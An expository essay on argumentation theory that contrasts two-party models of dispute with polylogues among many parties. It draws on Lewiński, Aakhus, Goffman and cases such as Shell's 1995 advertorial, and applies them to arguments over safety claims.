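# Polylogues: Argument Among Many Parties, and What It Means for Disputes Over a Safety Claim

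## The two-party model of argument and the idea of a polylogue

A polylogue is an argument among three or more parties who defend distinct positions. The word combines the Greek *poly*, many, and *logos*, which can mean discourse, reason or account. For example, a town has a polylogue when the water company, the health office and the residents each argue for a different way of dealing with an old pipe.

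Argumentation theory, the study of how people give reasons and criticise them, has mostly used a two-party, or "dyadic", model, in which one person defends a claim, another doubts or attacks it, and they trade reasons until one gives way. In *Argumentation in Complex Communication* (2023), the philosopher Marcin Lewiński and the communication scholar Mark Aakhus call this the received view, and describe it as two parties arguing both sides of an issue, in one place and at one time, so that one may convince the other. They suspect that confusion over a Greek prefix contributed to this view. *Dia-logos* means "through discourse" and doesn't specify how many people take part, but readers easily take it for *di-logos*, discourse between two.

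The two-party model has real merits. It explains faults in argument that logic alone explains badly, and two of its versions show how.

### A protagonist, an antagonist and a set of rules

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed pragma-dialectics in the late 1970s and early 1980s. At its centre is an ideal, the critical discussion: the way two people would talk if all they wanted was to settle a difference of opinion on its merits. The protagonist defends a standpoint, or position, and the antagonist doubts it. The discussion has four stages, which Lewiński (2021), in *Speech Act Pluralism in Argumentative Polylogues*, sets out with the moves that belong to each:

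- **Confrontation.** The protagonist states a standpoint and the antagonist casts doubt on it.
- **Opening.** The antagonist challenges the protagonist to defend the standpoint, and the two agree on premises and on rules of discussion.
- **Argumentation.** The protagonist gives arguments. The antagonist asks critical questions and can request more.
- **Conclusion.** The protagonist upholds the standpoint or retracts it.

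When an antagonist merely doubts a standpoint, only the protagonist has the burden of proof, which is the duty to give reasons for a position when someone challenges it. If she instead asserts the opposite standpoint, she becomes its protagonist and has a burden of proof too. Pragma-dialecticians call this second kind of dispute "mixed", as Lewiński (2019) explains in *Argumentative Discussion*.

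On this theory, a fallacy is a breach of the rules. Under the first rule, discussants may not prevent each other from advancing or questioning standpoints. Someone who threatens a critic into silence breaks this rule, even though a threat contains no faulty inference. Lewiński (2013), in *Polylogical fallacies*, makes the same point about begging the question. "The car is safe because it is safe" is a valid inference, because if the premise is true, so is the conclusion. But the speaker has offered as a reason the very claim the other person doubts, and this fault is visible only when we take the other person into account.

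### A record of what each side has accepted

The point about begging the question goes back to *Fallacies* (1970), a book by Charles Hamblin, a philosopher in Australia. He proposed studying argument as a dialogue that works something like a game, with rules about which moves a speaker may make and when. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) traces the modern study of such games to that book and to a paper Hamblin published a year later.

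The central device is the commitment record. A commitment is a statement that a speaker has publicly accepted and that others can hold him to. It need not be a belief: an accused man who knows he is guilty can commit himself to his innocence and defend it in court. Each participant has a record, and each move changes it in a fixed way. With *C* for the speaker's record, *p* for any statement and *S* for a set of reasons, the rules that Prakken found throughout the literature are these:

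| Move | The speaker's record afterwards |
|---|---|
| Claim *p* | *C* ∪ {*p*} |
| Ask why *p* | *C*, unchanged |
| Concede *p* | *C* ∪ {*p*} |
| Give reasons *S* for *p* | *C* ∪ *S*, and in some systems more |
| Retract *p* | *C* − {*p*} |

In Prakken's running example, two people, Paul and Olga, argue about whether Paul's car is safe. Paul claims that it is, which puts that statement on his record. Olga asks why. He answers that it has an airbag, and that statement goes on his record too. Olga concedes that it has an airbag but claims that the car is not safe, so now Paul can ask her why. She cites newspaper reports of airbags that expanded without cause. Paul concedes that the newspapers printed this, but replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga does not challenge that reply and gives a different reason, that the car's maximum speed is very high. Paul then retracts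 his claim.

At the end, Olga's record contains her claim that the car is not safe, the airbag, the newspaper reports and the high speed. Paul's contains the airbag, the reports and his view of newspapers. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the proponent wins as soon as the opponent concedes the main claim, and the opponent wins as soon as the proponent retracts it. So Olga has won without answering Paul's point about newspapers, because her second argument made an answer unnecessary.

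Designers of these systems differ over details that matter more than they seem to. In the system that the philosopher Jim Mackenzie published in 1979, a claim goes on both the speaker's and the hearer's records, and it stays on the hearer's until the hearer challenges it, so silence counts as consent. This convention is at least workable with one hearer, because everyone knows who stayed silent.

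### Why the model starts from a yes/no question

Paul and Olga disagree about whether the car is safe, a question with two possible answers. The restriction to two answers is old. In *Topics*, Aristotle says that a premise in dialectic, his term for the art of arguing by question and answer, must have a form to which one can reply "Yes" or "No". This excludes "What is man?" and "How many meanings has 'the good'?" Aristotle suggests that the questioner can instead draw the distinctions himself and ask about them one at a time, such as whether good means this, or this. An open question then becomes a series of closed ones chosen by the questioner.

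A yes/no question creates the two roles almost automatically. Some people say yes, others say no or doubt the yes, and there is no third position. Lewiński and Blair (2011), in *Monologue, dilogue or polylogue*, give the familiar example of a criminal trial, where "Is Socrates guilty of corrupting youth?" calls for a prosecution and a defence. They add that assemblies also ask such questions, as when Athenians ask whether to go to war with Sparta.

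The two answers are contradictory, so exactly one of them is true, and showing that one is false shows that the other is true. But Van Eemeren and Grootendorst class it as a fallacy, and it is an easy one to commit, to treat a failed defence as proof of the opposite. If Paul fails to defend "my car is safe", he has not shown that the car is dangerous; he may just be a poor advocate. This fallacy is common in public disputes about safety, usually on both sides.

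An open question such as "Which car should we buy?" instead leads to contrary positions, which cannot both be true but can both be false.

### Six assumptions

Together, the two theories and the trial rest on six assumptions. An argument can violate one of them and still satisfy the others.

1. **There are two roles.** Any number of people may speak, but each of them defends the claim or challenges it. Theorists have always known that conversations can be larger than this. J. Anthony Blair, in 1998, defined a dialogue as an exchange between two people "(in its simplest form)", and the larger forms tend to stay in the brackets. Prakken's definitions allow several proponents and several opponents; he assumes that anyone left over is neutral.

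2. **The question has two answers.** Doubt is not a third answer, since a person who merely doubts has no position of her own to defend.

3. **Each move answers one opponent, and the two alternate.** Analysts write the order as a-b-a-b. When Paul speaks, nobody wonders whom he is answering or whether somebody else should have spoken first.

4. **The two share premises, and each can hold the other to a record.** They agree at the start on what they will take for granted. After that, whatever either of them accepts goes on a record that both can consult.

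5. **The arguing has one place with fixed rules.** In Prakken's formal scheme a single protocol lists the legal moves at every point, and the background knowledge that nobody may dispute stays the same from the first move to the last.

6. **It ends when one side gives way.** The challenger concedes or the defender retracts. One side's win is the other side's loss.

Aakhus and Lewiński (2014), in *Toward Polylogical Analysis Of Argumentation*, trace much of this picture to the law court, with its fixed venue, rules and participants, and its choice between guilty and innocent. Yet this favourite example of a two-party argument includes a third party, the judge or jury, who decides the outcome. That makes the court an odd model for the sixth assumption, since a defendant may protest his innocence to the end and still go to prison. Prakken puts such proceedings in a separate class, conflict resolution,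 in which a third party can settle the outcome whatever the two sides still maintain.

Pragma-dialecticians would agree that real arguments are messier than the two-party model. But their model is normative. It is a standard for telling good argument from bad, and a standard isn't refuted when people fall short of it. Lewiński and Blair accept this defence, but say that a case would still count against the model if the presence of further parties changed which moves are *reasonable*. If a reply that is good against one opponent is bad against two, or the other way round, then the standard itself should take the number of parties into account.

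Lewiński's example of three travellers shows what that might look like. The first wants to fly from Lisbon to Windsor with American Airlines, which takes 16 hours and costs €800. The second has found a British Airways flight that takes 14 hours at the same price, which settles the matter between the two of them. Then the third mentions an Air Canada flight that takes 12 hours and also costs €800. The second traveller argued that a faster flight at the same price is better, and that reason now counts against his own choice. He had to answer to more people than the one he was arguing with. A defender of the two-party model can reply that this is just two short arguments in a row, which seems fair when the three flights cost the same. It is harder to say whether the reply still works when the parties disagree about what matters.

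### What counts as a polylogue

Writers on polylogue differ in what they count. Kerbrat-Orecchioni (2004), in *Introducing polylogue*, counts the individuals who take part in the conversation. By her definition, which Lewiński quotes, a situation is polylogal if it brings together several "real live individuals", so three friends talking over lunch can hold a polylogue even if they agree about everything.

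Lewiński defines an argumentative polylogue as verbal interaction that involves argumentation among multiple parties with distinct positions. A position is a stated answer to the disputed question, and a party is one or more people who consistently defend it. If a parliament has two disciplined parties, one for a bill and one against, Kerbrat-Orecchioni would call their debate a polylogue with hundreds of participants, but on Lewiński's definition it is a two-party argument. It would become a polylogue only if some members defended a third position, such as a different bill. He also allows for an "inner polylogue", in which one person weighs several options alone.

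The two definitions serve different purposes. Kerbrat-Orecchioni, a conversation analyst, wants to describe how talk works when several people are present, including who gets the next turn, what happens when two people speak at once, and how one conversation splits into two. Counting people suits that purpose. Lewiński wants to judge arguments, and forty people who repeat one position add nothing new for an opponent to answer, so he counts positions instead.

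A drawback of his way of counting is that the number of parties depends on how the question is worded. Suppose two residents oppose a nuclear waste store near their town. One wants it built somewhere else, and the other wants the waste left where it is. They are one party if the question is "Should the town accept the store?" but two if it is "What should happen to the waste?" Lewiński's later paper, *Argumentative Discussion*, distinguishes a *side*, which is an answer set against its own negation, from a *position*, which is an answer set against its rivals. A *case* is a position together with the arguments for it. The residents share a side but hold different positions. Two people can also share a position but make quite different cases for it. The definition would still count them as one party, even though an opponent would have to answer each separately.

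### How the idea developed

Richard Sylvan, a logician in the same Australian group as Hamblin, published an essay on polylogue theory in 1985 and dedicated it to Hamblin's memory. Hamblin had treated logic as a special part of dialogue, and Sylvan in turn treated dialogue as a special part of polylogue, which has its own kinds of rule for many players. The participants could be computers or a committee of "three men and a dog", and even a hermit thinking alone counted. Sylvan suggested that the theory could support an account of fallacies, but he did not write one.

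Other people arrived at the word "polylogue" separately. Julia Kristeva used it in 1977 as the title of a book of literary theory, where it referred to the many voices within a text. The Austrian philosopher Franz Martin Wimmer used it from the 1990s for an ideal conversation among cultures in which each is open to influence from every other. Kerbrat-Orecchioni came to it from her earlier work on trilogues, or three-person conversations, in which she found that speakers follow no fixed order and rarely keep to even a steady a-b-c-a-b-c pattern. None of them set out to explain what makes an argument among many parties good or bad.

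Lewiński took up that unfinished part. In 2011 he thought a model for many parties should depart from the two-party model in as few points as possible. By 2014 he and Aakhus were arguing that two-party analysis could explain episodes of a public controversy but not the controversy as a whole, and they proposed to study such controversies by their players, positions and places. Their 2023 book goes much further. In the preface, they recall that they each began with online discussion, which at first seemed new to them, and later decided that it was not. They now hold that polylogue is the norm for "any argumentative discourse at all", including Socratic dialogues and legal disputes.

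That last claim seems to conflict with Lewiński's own definition, which excludes debates between two disciplined parties. One can reconcile them by saying that an argument that looks two-sided nearly always has other interested parties. This is plausible for courts and parliaments but seems less so for Paul and Olga. The modest version is easier to defend and is enough to challenge the six assumptions.

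### Safety claims and safety cases

A safety claim states that a system, such as a reactor, a waste store or an AI model, is acceptably safe for a stated use. Paul's "My car is safe" is nearly a safety claim, but it leaves out the use. Olga's point about maximum speed matters a good deal on a motorway and hardly at all on a slow drive to the shops, so the two of them may not have been disputing the same claim. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and people who bear the risk may judge this differently from people who profit from it.

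A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, for a safety claim. Paul offers his car's airbag as evidence that the car is safe, but he never says how it supports that conclusion. Prakken supplies the missing premise, that cars with airbags are usually safe. The writer of a safety case is supposed to state such premises so that readers can check them for weaknesses.

Four kinds of party commonly argue over a safety claim. The *developer* builds or runs the system, makes the claim and carries the first burden of proof. An *evaluator* tests the claim, and may report that the evidence is too weak to support or refute it. The *regulator* decides whether the system may be used, often on conditions that no other party proposed. A *critic* disputes the claim or questions whether safety was the right thing to ask about. A dispute can involve several parties of each kind, and one organisation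 can be two kinds at once, as when a developer tests its own system.

The dispute over oil trains that Aakhus and Lewiński studied had parties of all four kinds. On December 30, 2013, a train carrying crude oil hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, and caused a major fire. The next month, a *New York Times* reporter began an article about such accidents with a contest between producers and their critics. The reporter then brought in rail and oil trade associations, the National Transportation Safety Board, several federal regulators, the state's governor and the town's residents.

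## Parties, addressees and overhearers

The two-party model's roles of defender and challenger are hard to find at a public hearing. Imagine one about a nuclear waste store. An engineer reads out a statement that the company's lawyers wrote. She addresses the chairman, whose mind she is not trying to change. Residents sit at the back and may not speak until the afternoon, and a reporter takes notes for people who are not in the room. All of these people affect what the engineer can sensibly say, though most of them are not defending or challenging anything at that moment.

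Sociologists and linguists have described such situations in more detail than argumentation theorists have.

### Kinds of hearer

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) thought the word "hearer" covered too many things, because hearing what someone says is different from having an official place in the conversation. A ratified participant has an official place even if she has stopped listening, while a bystander has none but is close enough to hear. Goffman called a bystander an overhearer if he catches some of the talk by accident and an eavesdropper if he listens on purpose. He thought that conversations normally have bystanders, and that politeness requires bystanders to act as though they weren't there.

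The speaker usually directs a remark at one ratified participant, often just by looking at them. That person is the addressee, and the other ratified participants are unaddressed. When only two people are talking, the only ratified hearer is also the addressee, so the distinction doesn't arise.

An audience's role depends on the event. People at a poetry reading are supposed to imagine a reply without making one. Goffman notes that at a trial or a briefing, where something binding is going on, some hearers have more at stake and more right to be heard. A company can easily treat residents at a public meeting like a poetry audience when the residents think they are more like people at a trial.

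Herbert Clark and Thomas Carlson argued in 1982 that a speaker performs two acts with each utterance. She directs an ordinary act, such as an assertion, a promise or an apology, at her addressees. She also directs what they called an informative at all the participants, including those she isn't addressing, which lets them know jointly that she is performing the first act. If the engineer tells the chairman, "We will empty the store if water gets in," she makes that promise only to the chairman. But she also informs the residents of it, and they can quote it back to the company years later.

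A listener's official status in a conversation matters even when everybody hears the same words. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, had people direct a partner in arranging unusual figures. The directors began with long, indefinite descriptions and worked their way to short names as the pair built up common ground. Each director then did the task with a new partner. If the new partner had been a silent participant in the first conversation, the director went on using the short names. With other new partners, the references became less efficient, even when the partner had heard the first conversation and seen the figures.

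Nobody in this experiment disputed anything, so it is evidence about understanding, not agreement. It suggests that a speaker can assume a silent participant has followed the argument so far. Mackenzie's rule, which treats silence as consent, would also commit her to every unchallenged claim. That seems unfair to someone who never had a turn to object.

### Kinds of speaker

Goffman also divides the role of speaker into three. The *animator* produces the sounds, the *author* chooses the words, and the *principal* is the one whose position the words establish. In casual conversation one person is usually all three. In *Participation*, Goodwin and Goodwin (2004) give the example of a press secretary reading out a statement. The press secretary is the animator, the author may be a speech writer, and the principal is the head of state.

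The principal matters most in an argument, because commitments belong on the principal's record. When the engineer reads out the company's statement, the company is committed to it even if she privately doubts it. This also applies to writing. Clark (1996), in *Using language*, holds a drug company ultimately responsible for the warning on an aspirin bottle because the company approved the wording, even if one employee composed it.

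One person can also speak for different principals at different times, which Goffman compares to what committee members call "changing hats". If the engineer lives in the town, she might speak for the company in the morning and for herself in the afternoon. It would be unfair to accuse the company of contradicting itself because of what she said for herself. On Lewiński's definition, she is one participant who has spoken for two parties.

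The linguist Stephen Levinson (1988), in *Putting linguistics on a proper footing*, divided the roles further by separating who transmits a message, whose motive lies behind it and who gives it its form. A spokesperson, for instance, transmits another person's message in her own words. He also distinguished the addressee from the person the message is meant for. At the hearing, the engineer could address the chairman merely as an intermediary, so that the residents will hear.

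Goffman quotes the linguist Dell Hymes's complaint that the speaker-hearer model specifies "sometimes too many, sometimes too few, sometimes the wrong participants". If we want to know who is committed, counting the press secretary and the speech writer gives us too many participants. We also miss the residents if we look only for the addressee.

But a defender of the two-party model can accept all of this. Addressees and overhearers are defined by their relation to a remark, and protagonists and antagonists by their relation to a claim. A resident can therefore be an unaddressed hearer and also an antagonist, and the chairman can be the addressee without being a protagonist or antagonist. So the finer roles don't by themselves add a third side to the dispute. They are a problem for the model only if they affect what an arguer has done or whether she has argued well.

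### One remark, several hearers

In an example from Lewiński, overhearers do seem to affect what an arguer has done. At a conference dinner, a philosopher, X, privately tells his colleague Y that Y's paper was the best he has seen at the conference. The remark is a compliment and carries hardly any risk.

Now suppose X says the same sentence in front of a room of scholars. He sits on a prize panel with A, who thinks Y's paper is weak, and B, who has been defending it. X had been undecided. C is also in the room, and was arrogant the day before when discussing his own paper. X's sentence now compliments Y, disagrees with A, concedes to B and ranks C's work below Y's, and X intends each of them to recognise this. He may also insult everyone else who gave a paper, whether he wants to or not.

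A pragma-dialectician could describe X as having several two-party discussions at once, like a chess master who plays many opponents on separate boards. Lewiński replies that these discussions are not separate, because a move in one changes the state of another. When X concedes to B, X creates a majority against A.

The reply is good, but it doesn't quite refute the first assumption, because X and B are still for giving Y's paper the prize and A is against. The example counts more strongly against the idea that a remark is a single move with a single function, which is how the rules for commitment records treat it.

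A second example, which Lewiński takes from the philosopher Mary Kate McGowan, has consequences for the burden of proof. A philosophy department needs a new chair and nobody volunteers. Jane, a recent arrival and the only woman in the department, asks whether Ralph is eligible. Ralph is a long-serving instructor and the only person of colour there. On the surface, Jane is asking for information, which doesn't oblige her to give an argument. But her colleagues can also hear a proposal, for which she should give reasons, and a challenge to their unspoken expectation that the chair will be a white male professor. Ralph can hear encouragement to stand. After an awkward silence, Jane says she is only trying to be clear about the rules, and then gives a reason for choosing Ralph anyway. She can still deny that she proposed him, even though she has partly met a proposer's obligation to give reasons.

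The presence of onlookers can also explain why bad arguments succeed. A convincing fallacy is puzzling when only two people are arguing, since the victim has every reason to notice the trick and object. Lewiński draws on recent work by several theorists who suggest that the trick is often meant for someone other than the victim. A politician who calls an opponent too naive to have an opinion wants to convince the people watching, not the opponent herself, that she isn't worth listening to. She must then either keep quiet or spend her time on a tedious correction. In pragma-dialectics, the insult already counts as an attack on her freedom to take part, and that verdict needn't change. But the theory can't explain what the politician gained unless it includes the onlookers.

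### Audiences in rhetoric

Rhetoric, the study of persuasion, has always paid attention to people who listen without answering. Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who revived it as a theory of argument in the late 1950s, described a *composite audience*, made of factions with different views. Lewiński summarises two ways a speaker can deal with such an audience. She can offer several lines of argument, each suited to a different faction, or she can appeal to a *universal audience*, roughly all reasonable people as she imagines them, and use only premises she thinks everyone shares.

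Both have obvious drawbacks. When every faction hears every argument, a reason that pleases one may alarm another. An engineer who tells investors that the waste store will be cheap also tells the residents. Premises that everybody shares avoid this problem, but there may be few of them, and they may be too general to settle anything about a particular store.

Frans van Eemeren brought audiences into pragma-dialectics by distinguishing the *primary audience*, which the speaker actually wants to convince, from the *secondary audience*, through which he reaches the primary one. When a politician gives an interview, the journalist he is talking to is the secondary audience. The primary audience may be swing voters at home, whom he never addresses.

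Treating the voters as the antagonist preserves the two roles. It seems to describe many interviews correctly, and it explains why a politician can ignore a question without embarrassment. It works less well if the journalist is also a serious critic, since the politician then has two antagonists with different doubts. Another limitation is that the voters can't ask him a follow-up question.

### How many pairs

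Franz Martin Wimmer, the philosopher of intercultural polylogue, drew diagrams that show the difference between speaking to many people and arguing with them. He placed four parties, A, B, C and D, at the corners of a square. In the simplest diagram, arrows run from A to each of the others and none run back. Wimmer had in mind a dominant culture that addresses others as barbarians, but the diagram fits any speaker in front of a silent composite audience. He did not count it as a polylogue, even though it has four parties.

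In his final diagram every party influences every other, so the arrows have two heads and there are six of them: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. In general, each of *n* parties can face *n* − 1 others. Multiplying these gives *n*(*n* − 1), but this counts each pair twice, once from each end, so the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Two parties form one pair, three form three pairs, four form six and ten form forty-five. A single speaker addressing the rest of a group of *n* parties has only *n* − 1 relations to manage, or nine in a group of ten.

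The formula gives a maximum. In most disputes some pairs never address each other, and Wimmer had intermediate diagrams for partly mutual exchanges. Still, the difference between nine and forty-five gives a fair idea of how much an analyst can miss by studying only what one prominent speaker says to everyone else.

### Shell's advertorial on Nigeria

In November 1995 the oil company Royal Dutch Shell published "Clear thinking in troubled times", an advertorial (a paid advertisement in the style of an article), in major newspapers around the world. Critics accused Shell of being too close to Nigeria's military government, of neglecting the environment and local communities, and of complicity in the death of Ken Saro-Wiwa, a writer and environmental activist whom the government had just executed. Theorists of several schools have analysed Shell's text, and *Advancing Polylogical Analysis of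 Large-Scale Argumentation* (Aakhus and Lewiński, 2016) compares their analyses.

Van Eemeren and his colleague Peter Houtlosser identified two opposing parties, Shell and campaigners such as Greenpeace, and a supposedly neutral third party, the public. Van Eemeren later described the public as Shell's primary audience and the campaigners as its secondary audience. On this reading, Shell answered the campaigners to win over newspaper readers, and tried to separate the public from the campaigners so that it could treat the public as a possible ally. That explains why Shell would spend money on a reply that was never going to satisfy Greenpeace.

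Van Eemeren also noticed that Shell changed the subject. It began by defending itself against blame, but responded to the charge that it supported the regime by discussing policy, as though the question were what a company in its position should do.

However, when van Eemeren set out the moves step by step, he used a scheme with room for only one protagonist and one antagonist, so he merged the public and the campaigners into a single role, "Opponents". This makes it easier to list the doubts that Shell had to answer. But by his own account, Shell's strategy was to keep those two groups apart, and the scheme can't show that when they share a role.

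Christopher Tindale, who approached the text from rhetoric, described an audience that ranged from hostile to indifferent to sympathetic. He paid special attention to a group that van Eemeren had left out, the "sympathetic, but concerned" investors. They needed to hear that Shell had no intention of leaving Nigeria, which Tindale saw as the main message of the whole text. Ralph Johnson and Michael Leff made similar points. The presence of investors in the audience explains Shell's firmness, which would be hard to explain if the company had only wanted to calm the public. But Tindale still describes one speaker and a listening audience, as in Wimmer's simplest diagram. He examines what Shell said to each group, but not what the groups then said to Shell or to one another.

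Aakhus and Lewiński add Shell's competitors, the Nigerian government, Saro-Wiwa's family as potential litigants, the affected Ogoni communities, and legal authorities in Nigeria and the Netherlands. If we count the two countries' authorities separately, there are now ten players and up to forty-five pairs. For some of these players, Aakhus and Lewiński sketch likely answers to the question of blame and the question of policy:

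| Player | Is Shell to blame? | What should Shell do? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | No | Carry on much as before |
| Campaigners | Yes | Leave Nigeria |
| Investors | Perhaps no view | Stay, but change how it does business |
| Some Nigerians | Yes | Stay, and adopt policies that serve citizens |
| Competitors | Would prefer "no" | Leave Nigeria |

Shell's competitors might side with Shell on blame but with Greenpeace on policy. They might want Shell cleared, because someone could accuse them of similar practices, and still be pleased to see it go.

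Much of the longer list is conjecture. Aakhus and Lewiński infer what competitors would want from their interests, and cite no competitor who argued for it. By Lewiński's own definition, a position is something that somebody states, so a company that quietly hopes a rival will leave has a stake in the dispute but is not a party to it. Aakhus and Lewiński can answer that Shell's writers presumably had such people in mind, since careful writers anticipate objections that nobody has made yet. That is a good reason to include silent stakeholders when explaining why Shell wrote what it did, but a poor one when judging whether Shell answered its critics.

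Aakhus and Lewiński accept that the older readings work well for a single text by a single protagonist. But the parties to the wider dispute also fought over where to hold it, and Shell chose to answer in paid advertisements.

### Other people's voices in one text

An answer like Shell's does include the campaigners' accusations, but in words that Shell chose. Andrea Rocci's 2026 talk *From polyphony to polylogue* discusses this way of bringing a large dispute into one text. His main example is a comment in *Nature* in which Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argue that AI already has human-level intelligence. They spend most of the piece on arguments against their view. In one passage, they grant that language models do not form independent goals as humans do, but reply that "intelligence does not require autonomy".

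Rocci calls this a pattern of concession and counterargument. He hypothesizes that every counterargument contains some concession, because you must restate a reason and give it at least some recognition before you can answer it. If so, a text by one party always contains traces of the others, and an analyst can use these to identify which objections the writer has accepted a duty to answer.

In Goffman's terms, though, the objector in such a passage is only a figure in someone else's statement. The writers choose which objections to include and how strongly to put them. A developer could reply to twenty objections in a report on its own system without any critic taking part. Real critics did answer Chen and colleagues. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* the same year, and Rocci compares the two texts.

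### Coalitions and associates

Once there are three parties, two of them can combine against the third. With *n* parties, the number of groups that contain at least two of them and leave at least one out is 2ⁿ − *n* − 2, which is zero for two parties, three for three and ten for four. Coalitions therefore can't arise in a theory built on two parties. Aakhus and Lewiński list coalitions among the everyday features of conversation that such theories can't capture, along with remarks designed for several recipients and discussions that run side by side. In their book chapter *Embracing Polylogue*, Lewiński and Aakhus (2023) collect eleven "polylogical facts" of this kind from the literature and do not regard the list as complete.

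Bruxelles and Kerbrat-Orecchioni (2004), in *Coalitions in polylogues*, studied a radio discussion among film critics and meetings in notaries' offices during divorces. They distinguish coalitions that depend on the setting from those that do not. The distinction matters because if two officials from the same agency back each other at a hearing, their jobs may explain it, and an opponent learns little about the strength of their case. Agreement between a resident and a company engineer is more surprising and perhaps more informative.

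Unlike the members of a party, who defend one position, the members of a coalition may share only an objection. In a committee that Aakhus and Lewiński describe, A and D both oppose C's proposal but prefer different alternatives, so they are allies only until C gives up. If we call both of them "the opposition", we won't understand why the argument continues after that. The label fits the Shell example even less well, because the competitors there would need different allies for each question. "Defender" and "challenger" work well enough for describing where someone stands on one yes/no question, but they are much less useful as permanent labels for the people involved.

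Other people may also hold you to what your allies believe. The argumentation theorist Dima Mohammed discussed this in 2019 under the name "argumentative associates". Suppose a resident objects to the waste store because its access road passes a school. A well-known campaign against all nuclear power supports her, and she appears on its platform. Listeners may take her remarks about the road as part of a case against nuclear power, whatever she intended.

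Sometimes they will be right. If she signed the campaign's statement, she is one of its principals and the commitment is hers. But merely sharing a platform with the campaign doesn't commit her to its beliefs, and a company that rebuts the campaign has not yet said anything about the road. The fair course is to ask her whether she accepts the wider position. Assuming that she does is close to a fallacy Lewiński describes, in which an arguer answers one opponent by attacking another's commitments.

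Even the members of one party may not stay together for long. Alena Vasilyeva (2026), in *Inclusivity/exclusivity in Tango*, analysed a group discussion about problems that Argentine tango dancers face, especially whether tango is inclusive or exclusive. She found that participants' positions were closely tied to their identities and could shift as they talked. People who shared a position still differed in their views, and some alliances formed during the discussion. This is a problem for a definition that requires a party to defend its position consistently, because an analyst who lists the parties at the start may have the wrong list by the end. However, the evidence comes from one unusually relaxed discussion. The host had presented it as a chance to explore a complicated issue without having to settle it, and the participants accepted this, which probably made it easier for them to change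 their minds.

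## Questions with more than two answers

The two residents who opposed the waste store were on the same side while the question was closed, with yes and no as the only answers. On the open question of what should happen to the waste, the company wants to bury it here, one resident wants to bury it elsewhere, and the other wants to leave it where it is. Somebody may also suggest a plan nobody had thought of when the meeting began.

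The two-party model's second assumption is that a disputed question has two answers. Its defenders know that open questions exist, but they think an analyst can break an open question into closed ones, as Aristotle's questioner did, without losing anything that matters for judging the arguments. Whether they are right depends mostly on what a party gains by refuting another party's answer.

### What a refutation proves

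A party that refutes one answer to a yes/no question needs no further argument for the other. *Argumentative Discussion* quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that rejecting one answer and accepting the other are "one and the same".

The three plans for the waste are contrary. If burying it here is right, then burying it elsewhere is not, and neither is leaving it where it is. So a party that establishes its own answer has refuted all the others, but refuting another party's answer doesn't establish one's own. Suppose the company that wants to build here shows that the other site lies on an earthquake fault. Its own plan may look a little better because it has one fewer rival, but so may the plan to leave the waste where it is.

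To prove one of *n* contrary answers by elimination, the company would have to refute the other *n* − 1 and show that there are no other possible answers. The second step is easy to forget when only two people are arguing.

Contrary answers can also all be wrong. Lewiński discusses a newspaper commentary on the war in Kosovo whose writer saw no hope in a victory for NATO or the Kosovo Liberation Army, and certainly none in one for Slobodan Milošević. A reader who knew only that the writer opposed Milošević might have wrongly guessed that the writer was counting on NATO.

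Some answers to an open question don't compete. If a government asks how to reduce its deficit, one party may propose higher taxes on the rich and another fewer public employees. The government could do both, although supporters of each proposal may argue as if it couldn't. Lewiński's *Debating multiple positions in multi-party online deliberation* draws its distinction between sides, positions and cases from readers' comments in two British newspapers on the killing of Osama bin Laden.

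The wording of a question can hide some of its answers. The linguists Biezma and Rawlins compared plain yes/no questions with questions that spell out two alternatives, such as "Is the store safe, or is it not?" The second kind presupposes that there are no other alternatives, "cornering" the person who must reply. This is harmless when one of the two must be true, as in that example. "Do you want the store here, or do you want to leave the waste where it is?" also corners people, but it leaves out other possible answers, such as building the store elsewhere.

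### The third flight

Lewiński's example of three travellers shows how someone can successfully refute another position even though their own fails. Traveller A favours American Airlines (16 hours), B favours British Airways (14 hours) and C favours Air Canada (12 hours). Every ticket costs €800.

B's premise about faster flights at the same price proves that the British flight is better than the American one. But B's position is that they should buy the British ticket, which requires the British flight to be better than every other flight they could take. As long as A and B know of only two flights, B's premise is enough to establish that. Once C offers a better flight, B is still right that the British flight is better than A's, but wrong that they should buy the British ticket.

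Lewiński describes this as a problem of transitivity added to one of reciprocity. When two people argue, each can expect the other to meet the standards he applies. With a third party, B must also answer to C for a standard that he used only against A. Lewiński wonders whether C's move is a "transitive tu quoque" (Latin for "you too"). An ordinary tu quoque is often a poor argument, because a smoker's advice not to smoke may still be good. C's retort is better because it shows that B's proposal is wrong by a standard that B can't give up without also giving up his victory over A.

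The case is simple because one standard ranks all three flights. B's premise covers only flights at the same price, so it wouldn't apply to the Air Canada ticket if that cost €900. B could refuse to pay €100 to save two hours, C could think that was worth it, and A might care more about the number of stops. When parties use different standards, the first position can defeat the second, the second the third, and the third the first.

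### For, against or undecided

Blair doesn't think contrary positions refute the older view. In his commentary on Lewiński's 2011 paper, he writes that dialectic can involve any number of parties, but they always represent two of three points of view on a claim *p*: for, against or undecided. He counts people as against *p* whether they assert not-*p* or some contrary of *p*. So B is for the British ticket, and both A and C are against it. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton similarly wrote in 2006 that deliberation can involve many people and many proposals, but the argument on any given point has a pro side and a contra side.

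Blair recognizes that a debate can have more than two proposals. One of his examples of argument among many parties is a family deciding how to spend a holiday together. Once somebody suggests the lake, each family member is for it, against it or undecided, so Blair's scheme covers everyone.

However, people who are against the lake may have different things to prove. A daughter who says only that the family shouldn't go there has to show that something is wrong with the lake. Her brother, who wants to go to the mountains, has to show that the mountains are better than the lake and every other option. If the parents find out that the mountain hotel has closed, they have refuted him but not his sister, and they have learned nothing in favour of the lake. Under the two-party model, defeating the "against" side would leave the lake as the winner.

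Blair could reply that we should put the same question about each proposal in turn: the lake, the mountains and staying at home. That does recover the missing information, but it also shows how many different stances there are. With *n* contrary proposals, a consistent person can support one and reject the rest, which she can do in *n* ways. Or she can support none, and be either against or undecided about each, which she can do in 2ⁿ ways. The total is

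2ⁿ + *n*.

With one proposal there are Blair's three points of view, with two there are six, and with three there are eleven. His claim is correct for each proposal on its own, but it doesn't follow that the family's argument has two sides.

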